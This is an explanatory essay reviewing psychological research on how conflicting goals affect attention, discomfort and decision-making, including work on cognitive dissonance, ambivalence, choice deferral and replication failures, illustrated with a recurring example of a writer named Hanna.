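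Masicampo and Baumeister cited the Zeigarnik effect as evidence that unfulfilled goals persist in the mind. The failure of that effect removes some support for their starting point, but it doesn't contradict their results. People who list the tasks they remember are searching their memory on purpose, whereas an intrusive thought arises unintentionally. Psychologists sometimes use the same name for both. *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time* (Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek, 2026), for example, uses "Zeigarnik effect" for thoughts about work in people's free time. Zeigarnik also chose her participants' tasks, while people choose most of their own everyday goals.

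There is still reason to be cautious about the findings on plans. They come from a few experiments by one research team, and psychologists needed dozens of experiments to establish that the recall effect was unreliable.

### Switching before a task feels finished

In *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, Leroy (2009) studied what happens when people have to switch tasks. She calls the attention that stays on the earlier task "attention residue." In two experiments, people found it difficult to stop thinking about an unfinished task and did worse on the next one.

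In one of the experiments, people worked on a word task and then appraised CVs. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, those who had finished the word task under time pressure did better with the CVs than people who had not finished it or had finished it without time pressure. Finishing a task was therefore not enough to clear the mind of it. The people who had finished under pressure were the most confident that they had fully completed the task, and Leroy thinks this sense of closure let them give the CVs their full attention. Without a deadline, someone can finish a task and still wonder whether there was a better answer.

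Leroy's result fits well with the experiments on plans. People who made a plan could stop thinking about a goal they had not reached, while people who finished a task without time pressure may have kept thinking about it. In both cases, attention seems to depend on whether the person considers the matter settled for now. However, neither experiment required the goals to conflict, since a person can solve word puzzles and still judge CVs half an hour later.

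### Thinking about conflicting goals and acting on them

Emmons and King (1988), in *Conflict among personal strivings*, studied conflict between people's strivings, the things they typically try to do in everyday life. In two studies, a total of 88 undergraduates each listed 15 strivings and rated how much these conflicted with one another. They also rated their ambivalence about each striving, meaning how much they both wanted and didn't want to succeed at it.

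To measure conflict, students rated how success in one striving would affect another, from −2 (very harmful) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (very helpful), as *Interference and facilitation among personal goals* (Riediger, 2007) describes. Fifteen strivings require 210 ratings if students judge every pair in both directions. One pair that Emmons and King cite is wanting to keep one's relationships on a 50-50 basis and wanting to dominate, control and manipulate people.

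The ratings changed little over a year. Emmons and King also linked the ratings to distress and physical complaints. In their third study, they sampled students' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on strivings that conflicted with their other strivings, or that they were ambivalent about, but spent more time thinking about them.

The conflict argument would predict this, since the students thought more about these goals and did less about them. But conflict may have caused the extra thinking only indirectly, by keeping the students from acting. A striving that someone doesn't act on remains unfulfilled, so the students may have thought about theirs for the same reason that Masicampo and Baumeister's readers thought about their unfinished tasks. Some of the thinking may also have been useful, if it helped the students work out what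 to do.

The rating scale can also obscure cases where two goals both help and hinder each other. Exercise may make someone more effective at work by relieving stress, but also take up time she could have spent working. If she rates this pair 0, her answer looks the same as if the goals were unrelated. Riediger also reports an objection by Johannes Michalak and colleagues, who found that average scores in studies using the scale were too low to indicate conflict. A student with a high "conflict" score may have had goals that helped each other less than other students' goals did.

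Riediger and Freund (2004), in *Interference and Facilitation Among Personal Goals*, measured how much people's goals help each other separately from how much they hinder each other. In their first study, 111 adults in Berlin listed four important goals and answered six questions about each pair, in both directions. One question about hindrance was how often they spent less time on one goal than they would have liked because of another. People whose goals helped each other more said they put more into them. How much the goals hindered each other made no difference to how much people said they put in.

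This comparison is weak evidence about Emmons and King's result, because Riediger and Freund's measure of effort included how often people thought about a goal. If conflict makes people think more and do less, the two effects could have cancelled out. Riediger and Freund's other two studies avoid this problem. In the second, 145 people had just taken up exercise, and sports centres supplied attendance records for 107 of them over five months. In the first three months, neither how much exercise and people's other goals helped each other nor how much they hindered each other predicted attendance. In the last two, people went more often if the goals helped each other. For the third study, 81 of the same people kept diaries of what they did on nine days. Again, those whose goals helped each other did more to further them.

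In both studies, people whose goals hindered each other more also did slightly less, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Conflict may still have a modest effect, and some earlier studies of exercise and giving up smoking did find one. Riediger and Freund suggest that people may make up for conflict with extra effort, and give the example of a young mother who studies at night so that she can spend the day with her child, which would leave her less time to sleep.

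Emmons and King's students may therefore have neglected certain goals partly because their other goals did not help advance them. This doubt applies less to the finding that the students thought more about those goals, because Riediger and Freund did not test thinking separately.

The diaries also show that people's general ratings of their goals correspond only loosely to what they experience from hour to hour. For each activity, participants noted whether they wanted to be doing something else, or felt they ought to be. People who had reported more hindrance among their goals noted this more often, but the correlation was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many people whose goals compete for their time apparently don't feel torn between them at any given moment.

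### How commitment keeps other goals out of mind

People who are committed to a goal may think less readily of other goals while they pursue it. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting all else*, found evidence of this in six studies and called it goal shielding. Its strength varied with people's commitment, their tenacity in pursuing goals, their anxiety or depression, and their desire for definite answers.

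Shielding was stronger against alternatives that served the same broader purpose as the current goal, and weaker against those that would help achieve the current goal. While Hanna works on her chapter, she might forget about a short story she could be writing instead, but remember that she needs a book from the library. Similarly, in the research on interrupted tasks, people were less likely to go back to a task if they had meanwhile worked on a similar one, as though the second had taken the place of the first. Dinner with friends can't take the place of a chapter because it serves another purpose, so Hanna may find it harder to shut out the dinner than the short story.

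She wouldn't want to shut out everything. If she thought only about the chapter, she might not notice that a friend who has just texted her needs help. She has to accept some distraction to be able to change course when something more important comes up.

Shielding also depends on commitment, which a person can have without coherent preferences. If Hanna is devoted to the book on Monday and to her friends on Tuesday, she could shut out the other goal each day. Someone with coherent preferences who cared only moderately about each option might be distracted all week.

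### Whether coherence would free attention

The conflict argument depends on showing both that goals use up attention and that Hanna would get some of it back if her preferences were coherent.

Resolving the conflict often wouldn't stop her from thinking about the chapter. It could distract her at dinner simply because it isn't finished, and so could a tax form that conflicts with nothing she wants. If she gave up her friends for the sake of harmony and spent Friday reading a novel, she might still think about the chapter. Having fewer unfinished goals would help, but a person with perfectly coherent preferences can have dozens of them.

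Even when goals conflict, incoherent preferences may not be the cause. The psychologists Gorges and Grund distinguish conflicts over limited resources, such as time, energy and money, from conflicts in which the goals themselves, or the ways of reaching them, are incompatible. Hanna has to choose between her book and her friends on Friday evening, but with two free evenings she could have both. Her preferences can be coherent even if she wants more than fits into one evening. Three of the four questions that Riediger and Freund used to measure hindrance were about time, energy or money, so much of the conflict they recorded may have been over limited resources.

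The experiments on plans are an even bigger problem for the argument. Someone who makes a plan decides what she will do about one of her goals and when, but she keeps both goals and can rank them as before. If making a plan is enough to stop the intrusions, Hanna can have a clear head at dinner without changing any of her preferences.

Settling on a plan is itself a form of coherence, because her intentions for Friday and Saturday now fit together. But she could make such a plan even if she had gaps in her ranking, as Kay does.

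Plans of this kind may not work for every conflict. Hanna can move the chapter to Saturday, but someone who wants both equal relationships and control over other people can't resolve his conflict by scheduling. Whatever he plans, he has to act against one of his goals. Plans can still help with some conflicts like this. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) describes two field experiments with if-then plans, which specify in advance how to respond when a certain situation arises. Dieters used them against cravings for junk food, and athletes against disruptive thoughts and feelings, and the plans helped shield both groups' main goals. A dieter who still likes crisps might decide that if she starts to want some, she will make a cup of tea.

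Coherent preferences might still make it easier to stop reconsidering a decision. If Hanna's preferences run in a circle, there is always another evening she prefers to the one she chose, and each time she remembers it she has a reason to decide again. She wouldn't have that reason if she had chosen a clear favourite. However, none of these experiments compared people with coherent and incoherent preferences, so we can't say how much attention coherence would save.

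A plan also has to be believable. If Hanna has broken her last three promises to write on Saturday, she may find it hard to mean a fourth, and the chapter will probably keep coming to mind at dinner. Her peace of mind on Friday then depends on how far she can rely on herself to write on Saturday, and being able to rely on one's future self is one of the benefits in the trade argument. Misplaced trust might also work for a while. The filmgoer who put off her report each week, sincerely expecting to write it the next, could have watched three films without thinking about it.

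## How inner conflict causes discomfort

According to the conflict argument, being pulled two ways also feels bad. If it didn't, Hanna might not mind thinking about her chapter during dinner. Psychologists have studied this feeling since the 1950s, mostly as ambivalence or cognitive dissonance. Ambivalence means evaluating the same thing both positively and negatively at once. Hanna is ambivalent about the dinner if she likes it for the company but dislikes it for taking up an evening she could have spent writing. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that psychologists attribute to clashing attitudes, beliefs or actions.

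### Before and after a decision

In *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*, Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld (2025) distinguish ambivalence, which people feel before deciding because their evaluations conflict with each other, from dissonance, which they feel after committing themselves because the commitment conflicts with one of those evaluations. At five on Friday, Hanna doesn't know what to do and worries that she will regret her choice. By six she has told her friends that she is coming, so she is no longer unsure, but she may feel guilty about the chapter.

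Ambivalence makes dissonance more likely, because someone who evaluates something both positively and negatively has to act against one of those evaluations whatever she does. But people can also feel dissonance without having been ambivalent, for example if they are sure a task is boring and an experimenter gets them to call it fun.

A clear preference for the dinner could therefore spare Hanna the ambivalence, but not necessarily the guilt.

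### What makes mixed feelings unpleasant

Most mixed feelings don't bother people most of the time. Hanna may have thought for years that her brother is both generous and vain without being troubled by it. Experiments suggest that holding two opposed evaluations becomes unpleasant only under certain conditions.

Conflicting evaluations cause discomfort only when they come to mind at about the same time. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people about controversial subjects such as abortion and capital punishment. People with mixed views were more likely to feel conflicted if they could quickly recall both their positive and negative evaluations.

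Conflicting evaluations also have to be relevant to the judgment at hand to cause discomfort. Nohlen and colleagues, in *Affective responses to ambivalence are context-dependent* (2016), recorded people's facial muscle activity while they judged others. Participants might learn that Bob was intelligent and dominant. Their faces showed negative feelings when they judged whether he would be a good collaborator, since both traits are relevant to that, but not when they judged whether he could write a good research paper.

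In *Ambivalence and decisional conflict as a cause of psychological discomfort* (2008), Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues tested whether the discomfort of ambivalence depends on having to make a choice. In the first of three experiments, they varied how ambivalent people were about an issue and whether they had to take a side, for example by deciding whether to write an essay for or against it. Ambivalent people showed more physiological arousal, a bodily sign of tension, but only when they had to choose. Arousal alone doesn't show that they felt bad, since excitement causes it too, but in the third experiment people's own reports linked their discomfort to specific negative emotions.

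The second experiment suggests that choosing is unpleasant because people are uncertain about the consequences. The researchers asked people how uncertain they were about the decision, and uncertainty about its consequences statistically explained the link between ambivalence and arousal. This analysis can't prove that the uncertainty caused the arousal. But in later experiments by Itzchakov and van Harreveld, people felt more ambivalent when they were aware that they might regret taking one side.

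Hanna's discomfort on Friday may therefore be largely worry about what will happen afterwards. If so, the conflict argument depends on the future more than it first appears to. If Friday were her last evening, she might still wonder which choice she would enjoy more, but she couldn't worry about regretting her choice next month.

People can also feel torn even when their own evaluations all agree. Buttlar and colleagues describe studies in which people felt ambivalent because others disagreed with them, because they expected to come across opposing information, or because they wished they had a different attitude. Hanna might love her Friday dinners without reservation and still feel torn because she wishes she were the kind of writer who stayed in. Making her evaluations of the dinners more consistent wouldn't help, because they already agree.

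### Festinger's theory of dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger set out his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Gawronski and Strack explain in *Cognitive Consistency as a Basic Principle of Social Information Processing* (2012) that he called two thoughts dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. One of his examples was a person who believes people will soon reach the moon, but also that nobody can build a device that leaves the atmosphere. Another was someone standing in the rain who can see no sign that he is getting wet. Festinger thought such inconsistencies cause discomfort, which motivates people to remove the inconsistencies. The discomfort is greater when the thoughts are important, and when a larger share of a person's relevant thoughts clash.

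By this definition, Hanna's circular preferences among the three evenings are dissonant only if she thinks preferences should be transitive. She also has to notice the circle, which is easy to miss because any two of her three preferences are consistent with each other. She would find nothing wrong until she considered all three.

People probably have many inconsistent beliefs and preferences that never cause them discomfort, because they don't notice the inconsistencies. According to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, whose work Gawronski and Strack summarise, someone who wanted to check 100 beliefs thoroughly for consistency would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. At a million possibilities a second, this would take longer than the universe has existed.

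Most researchers have tested the theory on people who act against their attitudes. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to say that a boring task had been fun. Afterwards, those who had received a small payment rated the task more highly than those who had received a large one. Festinger argued that a large payment gives people a good enough reason to say something untrue, while those who receive a small one relieve their discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

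Some psychologists doubt that people want consistency for its own sake. Kruglanski and Shteynberg think how an inconsistency feels depends on whether the person wants a particular belief to be true. If Hanna believes she can't write and then gets a wonderful review, the review contradicts her belief, but she will probably be delighted.

### Discomfort as an aid to action

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones propose that inconsistency is unpleasant because it can interfere with effective action. People often act on what they know, so conflicting thoughts can push them towards incompatible actions. Their immediate aim in resolving the conflict is to get rid of the bad feeling, but the feeling is useful because resolving the conflict lets them act. If Hanna has decided to stay in and write, she will find it easier to start once she has persuaded herself that the dinner would have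 been dull.

In 2002 they tested part of this proposal by asking people to choose between two almost equally attractive options. Some had first thought through the steps needed to complete a project, which was meant to prepare them for action. Others had written about something neutral, such as an ordinary day. The first group changed their attitudes more after the choice. This supports the idea that people change their attitudes in order to act, although the result concerns attitudes, not discomfort.

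If the Harmon-Joneses are right, inner conflict would be a problem even for someone with only one evening left, because she still has to act that evening. But future actions can matter too. In 1960 the psychologist Jack Brehm found that people felt more dissonance if they pledged to eat a disliked vegetable repeatedly over the next few weeks than if they had to eat it only that day. A commitment that helps Hanna rely on her later selves could therefore also make her more uncomfortable tonight.

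### A test in 39 laboratories

Many psychologists came to believe that people feel dissonance mainly when they freely choose to act against their attitudes. They usually tested this by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion, a method called induced compliance. They reminded some participants that they could refuse and simply told others to write. People with no choice can blame the experimenter, so they should have less reason to change their attitudes.

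Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this test with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only 30 participants and an unusually large effect. They excluded some students, such as those who had guessed the purpose, which left 3,822 for the main comparison.

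In most laboratories, the students learned that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. Two groups wrote arguments for the increase, one after a reminder that they could refuse and the other after a simple instruction. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should look into. All the students then rated the increase and described how they had felt while writing. Most had also given their opinion of the increase at least a week earlier.

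| Average rating | Argued for higher fees, could refuse | Argued for higher fees, told to write | Wrote about other policies, could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
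| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes or their discomfort. The essay topic affected both. Students who argued for the increase became about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies. They also felt more conflicted, by about 0.7 points out of five, but only slightly more uncomfortable, by about 0.3 points, so they seem to have noticed the conflict more than they suffered from it.

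The discomfort doesn't appear to have caused the change in attitude. Among students who had argued for the increase and could have refused, those who felt more uncomfortable were less favourable to it afterwards. Taking discomfort into account didn't reduce the difference in attitude between this group and the students who wrote about other policies. This may be because the strongest opponents of the increase were both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. The students also described their discomfort only after rating the increase, so those who had changed their minds may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not design the experiment to test the role of feelings.

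Another explanation for the change in attitude is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. This wouldn't explain why they felt uncomfortable, but inconsistency may not explain that either. They believed that a committee would use their arguments when deciding whether to raise fees. Some may have felt bad because they thought they were helping to make their own education more expensive.

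### Whether the replication failed for a reason

Critics of the replication suggested that students who were simply told to write still felt too free. On average, those students rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. The Harmon-Joneses argued that these students may have felt dissonance too, which would hide the effect of having a choice.

Members of the replication team reply in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings of freedom among people with little choice. The researchers who ran those studies still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

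Pauer and colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. But Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opponents of the increase might have felt less free to refuse and been less willing to change their minds. And among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

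Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the whole theory, but they show that the earlier evidence from this method was weak. Most of the earlier studies they list averaged fewer than 20 people per group, and none averaged more than 70. They also warn that the theory can become impossible to test. If people don't change their attitudes, a defender can always say they reduced their dissonance in another way, such as by deciding the issue didn't matter.

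### Ratings that change without any change of mind

Other evidence for dissonance comes from free-choice experiments, which Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. According to dissonance theorists, people feel uncomfortable about giving up something attractive, so they exaggerate the difference between the two items.

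In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings of chosen and rejected items could move apart even if people's preferences stayed the same. Suppose Hanna's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4 out of 10, but each rating she gives is one point too high or too low, with equal probability. Sometimes she will rate both posters 5. The experimenter sees a tie and offers her that pair. She chooses the poster she already preferred, although the first ratings hid that preference. When she rates the posters again, the ratings will average 6 and 4, so the chosen one will seem to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point.

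Researchers can correct for this by asking a second group to rate the items twice before choosing. In the example, this group's ratings would also move apart by two points on average, even though nobody had chosen yet. Only a larger difference in the first group would be evidence that choosing had changed their preferences. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined studies that avoided the problem and still found that choosing changed preferences.

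Random errors in the ratings also don't easily explain the Harmon-Joneses' experiment with people who were ready to act. The errors should have affected both groups, unless thinking about a project changed how closely people's choices followed their preferences.

But even a real change in preferences doesn't show that people were suffering. Hanna might start to like the poster on her wall because she looks at it every day and notices its good points. To support the conflict argument, researchers need to measure how people feel as well as what they come to prefer.

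The studies of ambivalent people who have to choose provide more direct evidence of this kind, because they recorded both physical signs of tension and people's own reports. The large replication also somewhat supports the claim that acting against one's opinion is unpleasant, though the effect on discomfort was small. None of these experiments tested whether circular preferences are unpleasant in themselves, or whether people feel better after making their preferences coherent. The evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that people feel uncomfortable when they must choose between things that matter to them and don't know how the choice will turn out.

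### How often the discomfort returns

An hour of discomfort on one Friday is not a serious harm, but Hanna has to choose again every week, and each choice could revive the conflict. Buttlar and colleagues cite studies that followed people for months or years and found that their feelings of ambivalence could be quite stable.

In *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping*, Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld found that people differ in how often their ambivalence returns. They propose that people find the repetition itself unpleasant and so put more effort into resolving the conflict. Pauer and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a large study of how often people felt conflicted again about their commitments in everyday life.

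These studies help explain why a small conflict might be worth resolving. If choosing between the book and her friends makes Hanna miserable for ten minutes every Friday, she loses almost nine hours a year. Someone with a much deeper conflict about a one-time decision, such as whether to sell her childhood home, may lose less time to it.

### Whether goal conflict makes people unhappy

Psychologists, including Emmons and King in their research on strivings, have also studied whether people whose goals conflict are unhappier in general. A 2017 meta-analysis of many such studies by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal found that people with more goal conflict tended to report more distress and lower well-being. But researchers had defined and measured goal conflict in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

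*Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) found weaker evidence linking well-being to conflict between goals than to three related ideas: ambivalence, self-discrepancy (the gap between how people see themselves and how they want or think they ought to be), and self-concordance (pursuing goals that fit one's own interests and values). These results suggest that Hanna's lack of time for both her book and her friends may be less of a problem than doubts about whether she wants to write the book at all, which a consistent timetable would not remove.

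Even a strong link between conflict and distress wouldn't show that conflict makes people distressed. Distress could create conflict. If Hanna became depressed, she would have less energy, so two goals that used to fit easily into her week might begin to compete. Depression might also make her more pessimistic, so that she rated her goals as more incompatible. Or something else could cause both conflict and distress. If her mother fell ill, Hanna would be sad and have less time for everything else, even if her conflicting goals had no effect on her mood.

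The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey in which researchers from Exeter and Edith Cowan University asked more than 200 young adults about conflict between their goals and ambivalence towards particular goals. Each was independently linked to more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that a person's symptoms would get worse over the following month.

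This counts against the idea that goal conflict quickly makes people more depressed or anxious, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. The conflict ratings of Emmons and King's students changed little over a year, so many people in the survey may have had the same conflicts for a long time. If those conflicts had already made them unhappy, their symptoms could have been high from the start without rising further. A small effect would also be hard to detect in a month among a few hundred people. The result doesn't show that distress causes conflict either, since that would require evidence that distressed people later develop more conflict.

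Researchers could learn more by comparing the same person at different times, for example by checking whether Hanna feels worse in weeks when her goals clash. This would rule out lasting differences between people, such as a general tendency to worry, as the explanation, but a bad week could still cause both the conflict and the distress.

In the experiments on ambivalence, researchers avoided this problem by controlling who had to choose, but they studied only brief discomfort about a single issue. An experimenter can make someone tense by asking her to take a side in an essay, but can't easily give her two incompatible ambitions and see how she feels a year later.

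The direction of causation also affects what Hanna should do. If her conflicting goals are making her unhappy, she might feel better after giving one up. But if depression has left her without the energy for both, giving up her friends for the sake of consistency could make her feel worse.

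## How inner conflict changes thinking and choosing

According to the conflict argument, clashing goals make people think and choose worse. Suppose a friend asks Hanna on Wednesday whether she is coming to dinner on Friday, and she still hasn't decided by Friday afternoon, when the restaurant has no seats left. Her delay looks like an example of this, but people also put off choices for other reasons, and some experiments suggest that conflict can improve thinking.

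### Putting off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children. The shop had two attractive ones, and he found it so hard to choose between them that he bought neither. If there had been only one, he would happily have bought it.

Tversky and Shafir looked for the same behaviour in experiments in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the results in detail. In one experiment, three groups of students imagined that they wanted a CD player and were passing a shop with a one-day sale. Each group saw a different offer.

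| On offer | Students | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99 | 121 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at $105 | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

More students wanted to wait when they could choose between two good players than when they could only buy the Sony. This is odd if people simply choose what they value most. Someone who would buy the Sony when it is the only player on offer prefers it to waiting. She might buy a better Aiwa instead, but having that option shouldn't make her prefer waiting to the Sony.

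The second bargain may have suggested to students that good players are often cheap, which would be a sensible reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir tried to rule out this explanation by having students review all 12 apartments or 12 gambles in advance. The students then either chose between two of them or asked for another at some cost or risk. They asked for another 64 percent of the time when each option was better in one respect, such as a cheaper apartment and one closer to campus, compared with 40 percent when one option was plainly better.

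In another experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could exchange the money for a prize. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75 percent took it. When they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic pens, only 47 percent took either.

These results may not be reliable. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that nobody has yet shown a robust link between conflict and delay in experiments of this kind. Simonson had co-written a review of the original results with two others in 1993.

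The original results are open to doubt too. The share of students who would wait was 12 percentage points higher with the better Aiwa on offer, but with about 120 students in each group, the margin of error is about as large. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between 46 percent and 24 percent, but the replications also covered comparisons like that one.

A related finding has also replicated poorly. Psychologists had proposed that when people can decline to choose, compromises and options that are average in every respect lose the most takers. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine replications in which the chance to decline did not consistently draw people away from any particular kind of option.

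### Other reasons to wait

People also put off important decisions more than unimportant ones. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) found this in seven experiments, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, but it disappeared when one option was clearly best. Hanna might therefore take weeks to choose a publisher and a minute to choose a wine, although she finds the wines just as hard to compare.

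Sometimes people wait because they don't yet know why they would act. In another experiment by Tversky and Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. About 67 students read each version of the story. Of those told they had passed, 54 percent chose to buy the holiday, as did 57 percent of those told they had failed. Of those told the result would arrive only after the offer expired, 32 percent chose to buy it and 61 percent chose to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

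Many of these students apparently paid for news that would not have changed their decision. They would probably have taken the holiday either way, as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing, but without the result they had no definite reason to go.

### Slow choices and coherent preferences

Even when conflict delays a decision, the person's preferences may be coherent. Suppose Hanna definitely prefers the dinner to writing, but only slightly. Memories come to mind one at a time, each favouring either the dinner or writing, and she decides when one option is five memories ahead.

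If nine in ten of her memories favour the dinner, she needs to recall about 6 on average to decide. If only 55 in 100 do, she needs about 23. A utility function could represent her ranking in both cases, and the second decision takes longer only because the options are closer. In the second case she will also choose writing over the dinner about 27 percent of the time, so someone who watched her over several Fridays might think her preferences kept changing.

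A quick decision doesn't show that someone's preferences are coherent, either. Hanna's preferences ran in a circle, but she firmly preferred one of any two evenings to the other, so she could have chosen quickly each time. A coherent person can also be slow to choose between things she likes almost equally, though she loses little if she picks the slightly worse one. The conflict argument therefore can't include every slow decision among the harms of incoherence.

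*The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) presents a model in which people with stable values avoid hard choices. It builds on the standard logit model, in which each option has a weight and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. If the Sony has a weight of 2 and waiting has a weight of 1, the standard logit predicts that people wait one time in three, close to the 34 percent in the experiment. If the better Aiwa also has a weight of 2, adding it should reduce waiting to one time in five.

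Gerasimou lets the weight of waiting depend on what else is available, so that it can rise when the decision is difficult. If it rises from 1 to 3.4 while the players' weights stay the same, the model predicts that people choose each player 27 percent of the time and wait 46 percent of the time, exactly as the students did. The model could fit almost any data if waiting could take any weight in any situation, so Gerasimou concentrates on two more restricted versions. The model shows that delay can come from the difficulty of choosing, even when people value the options consistently.

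### Finding a reason to choose

People have ways to resolve a conflict between options they consider equal. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people what value of coupons, added to $32 in cash, would make a package as attractive as $20 in cash and $18 in coupons. A week later, he had them choose between the two packages they had made equal. If people had no preference, their choices should have split about evenly. Instead, 88 percent chose the package that offered more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons.

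Shafir and colleagues suggest that people want a choice they can justify, and "cash matters more to me" is a better justification than a coin toss. Consistently favouring one of two packages they value equally is slightly incoherent, but it lets them decide, and they lose nothing by their own earlier valuation.

People can also become more convinced of one option while they are still deciding. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) studied this in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, using an invented lawsuit. An investor posted a gloomy message about a software company on an online message board, and the company went bankrupt and sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed about six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it didn't.

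Fifty students first rated similar claims without knowing about the lawsuit. They then read the case as if they were the judge, but the experimenters told them to hold off deciding because another judge was about to rule on a similar case. Their ratings still shifted towards a consistent position, as they came to see one side's arguments as stronger and the other's as weaker. The same thing happened in two further experiments, where students had only to memorise or understand the case.

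This differs from the attitude change in Festinger's theory of dissonance, which he thought began only after people had committed themselves. Simon, Holyoak and their colleagues explain this earlier change as constraint satisfaction, in which judgments adjust to one another until they fit together. If Hanna leans slightly towards the dinner because an old friend will be there, the company may start to seem more important and the chapter less urgent. Those judgments strengthen her leaning, which then affects the judgments again, and after a few rounds a close decision can seem obvious.

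### Coherence that fades

If this new agreement lasted, every hard decision would leave a person with somewhat different preferences. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) tested whether it lasts. The researchers asked 28 students to imagine choosing between two marketing jobs. One had a short commute and a private office, but a lower salary and little holiday. The other paid more and gave better holidays, but had a long commute and a cubicle.

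The students rated each feature from −5 to +5 before they saw the offers, when they chose, and a week later. On average, their ratings favoured the job they chose by 0.41 points before they saw the offers, 0.95 when they chose, and 0.10 a week later. The last figure was not reliably different from the first.

In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. For one pair of jobs, the average advantage of the chosen job rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and then fell to 1.01. For the other pair, the ratings of students who chose the lower-paid job also returned to about their original level. But students who chose the higher-paid job still favoured it by 1.19 points, compared with 0.31 before they saw the offers. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this but suggest that people may think harder when they give up a pleasant office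 and a short commute for money.

Another exception comes from the first experiment, in which the students also rated how important each feature was, from 0 to 8. For features on which their chosen job was worse, average importance fell from 5.7 to 4.57 during the decision and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. Perhaps they disliked a long commute about as much as before but still considered commuting less important. With only 28 students, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the whole shift as temporary.

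If most of the shift fades, people can be coherent long enough to make a decision without staying coherent afterward, which weakens the conflict argument's case for lasting coherence. Hanna doesn't need to settle permanently how much her book matters compared with her friends, because she may be able to bring her preferences into enough agreement each Friday to choose.

It helps her much less in dealing with her future selves. Suppose she decides on Monday to spend Saturday writing. While she is deciding, the chapter may seem exciting and her other options dull. By Saturday, the chapter is again only slightly more attractive than the alternatives, as it was before she started thinking about it. If she relied on Monday's enthusiasm to predict what she would do, she trusted her later self too much.

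She could also lose money. Say a coat is usually worth $100 to her, but $130 while she is talking herself into buying it. If she pays $120, she will own a coat she would not have bought an hour later. Simon and colleagues think such shifts might explain why people buy clothes they never wear, and why shops can easily sell an expensive warranty just after a customer has chosen a product. They did not test either suggestion.

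Fading can help with later choices, though. If Hanna took a job by convincing herself that long commutes don't matter, and she kept believing it, she could accept a worse commute next time. Because the shift fades, her next choice can reflect what she usually cares about. But the original conflict may also return. The job would again seem only slightly better than the alternative, and she may begin to regret taking it.

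How quickly this happens probably depends on the decision. The jobs were imaginary, and before asking for the final ratings, the experimenters told the students that both offers had disappeared, so the students had no choice left to defend or regret. Simon and colleagues expect a different pattern when people keep returning to a decision, as when someone regrets buying her car every time she fills it with petrol. They also expect shifts to last longer when people learn something from an unfamiliar choice.

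The wording of the questions may also have contributed. When deciding, students rated a cubicle "at Bonnie's Best", one of the two companies, but in the other questionnaires they rated cubicles in general. A cubicle at a company that pays well may seem less bad because the salary makes up for it. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could explain why all the features moved in the expected direction.

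### When the reasons fit too well

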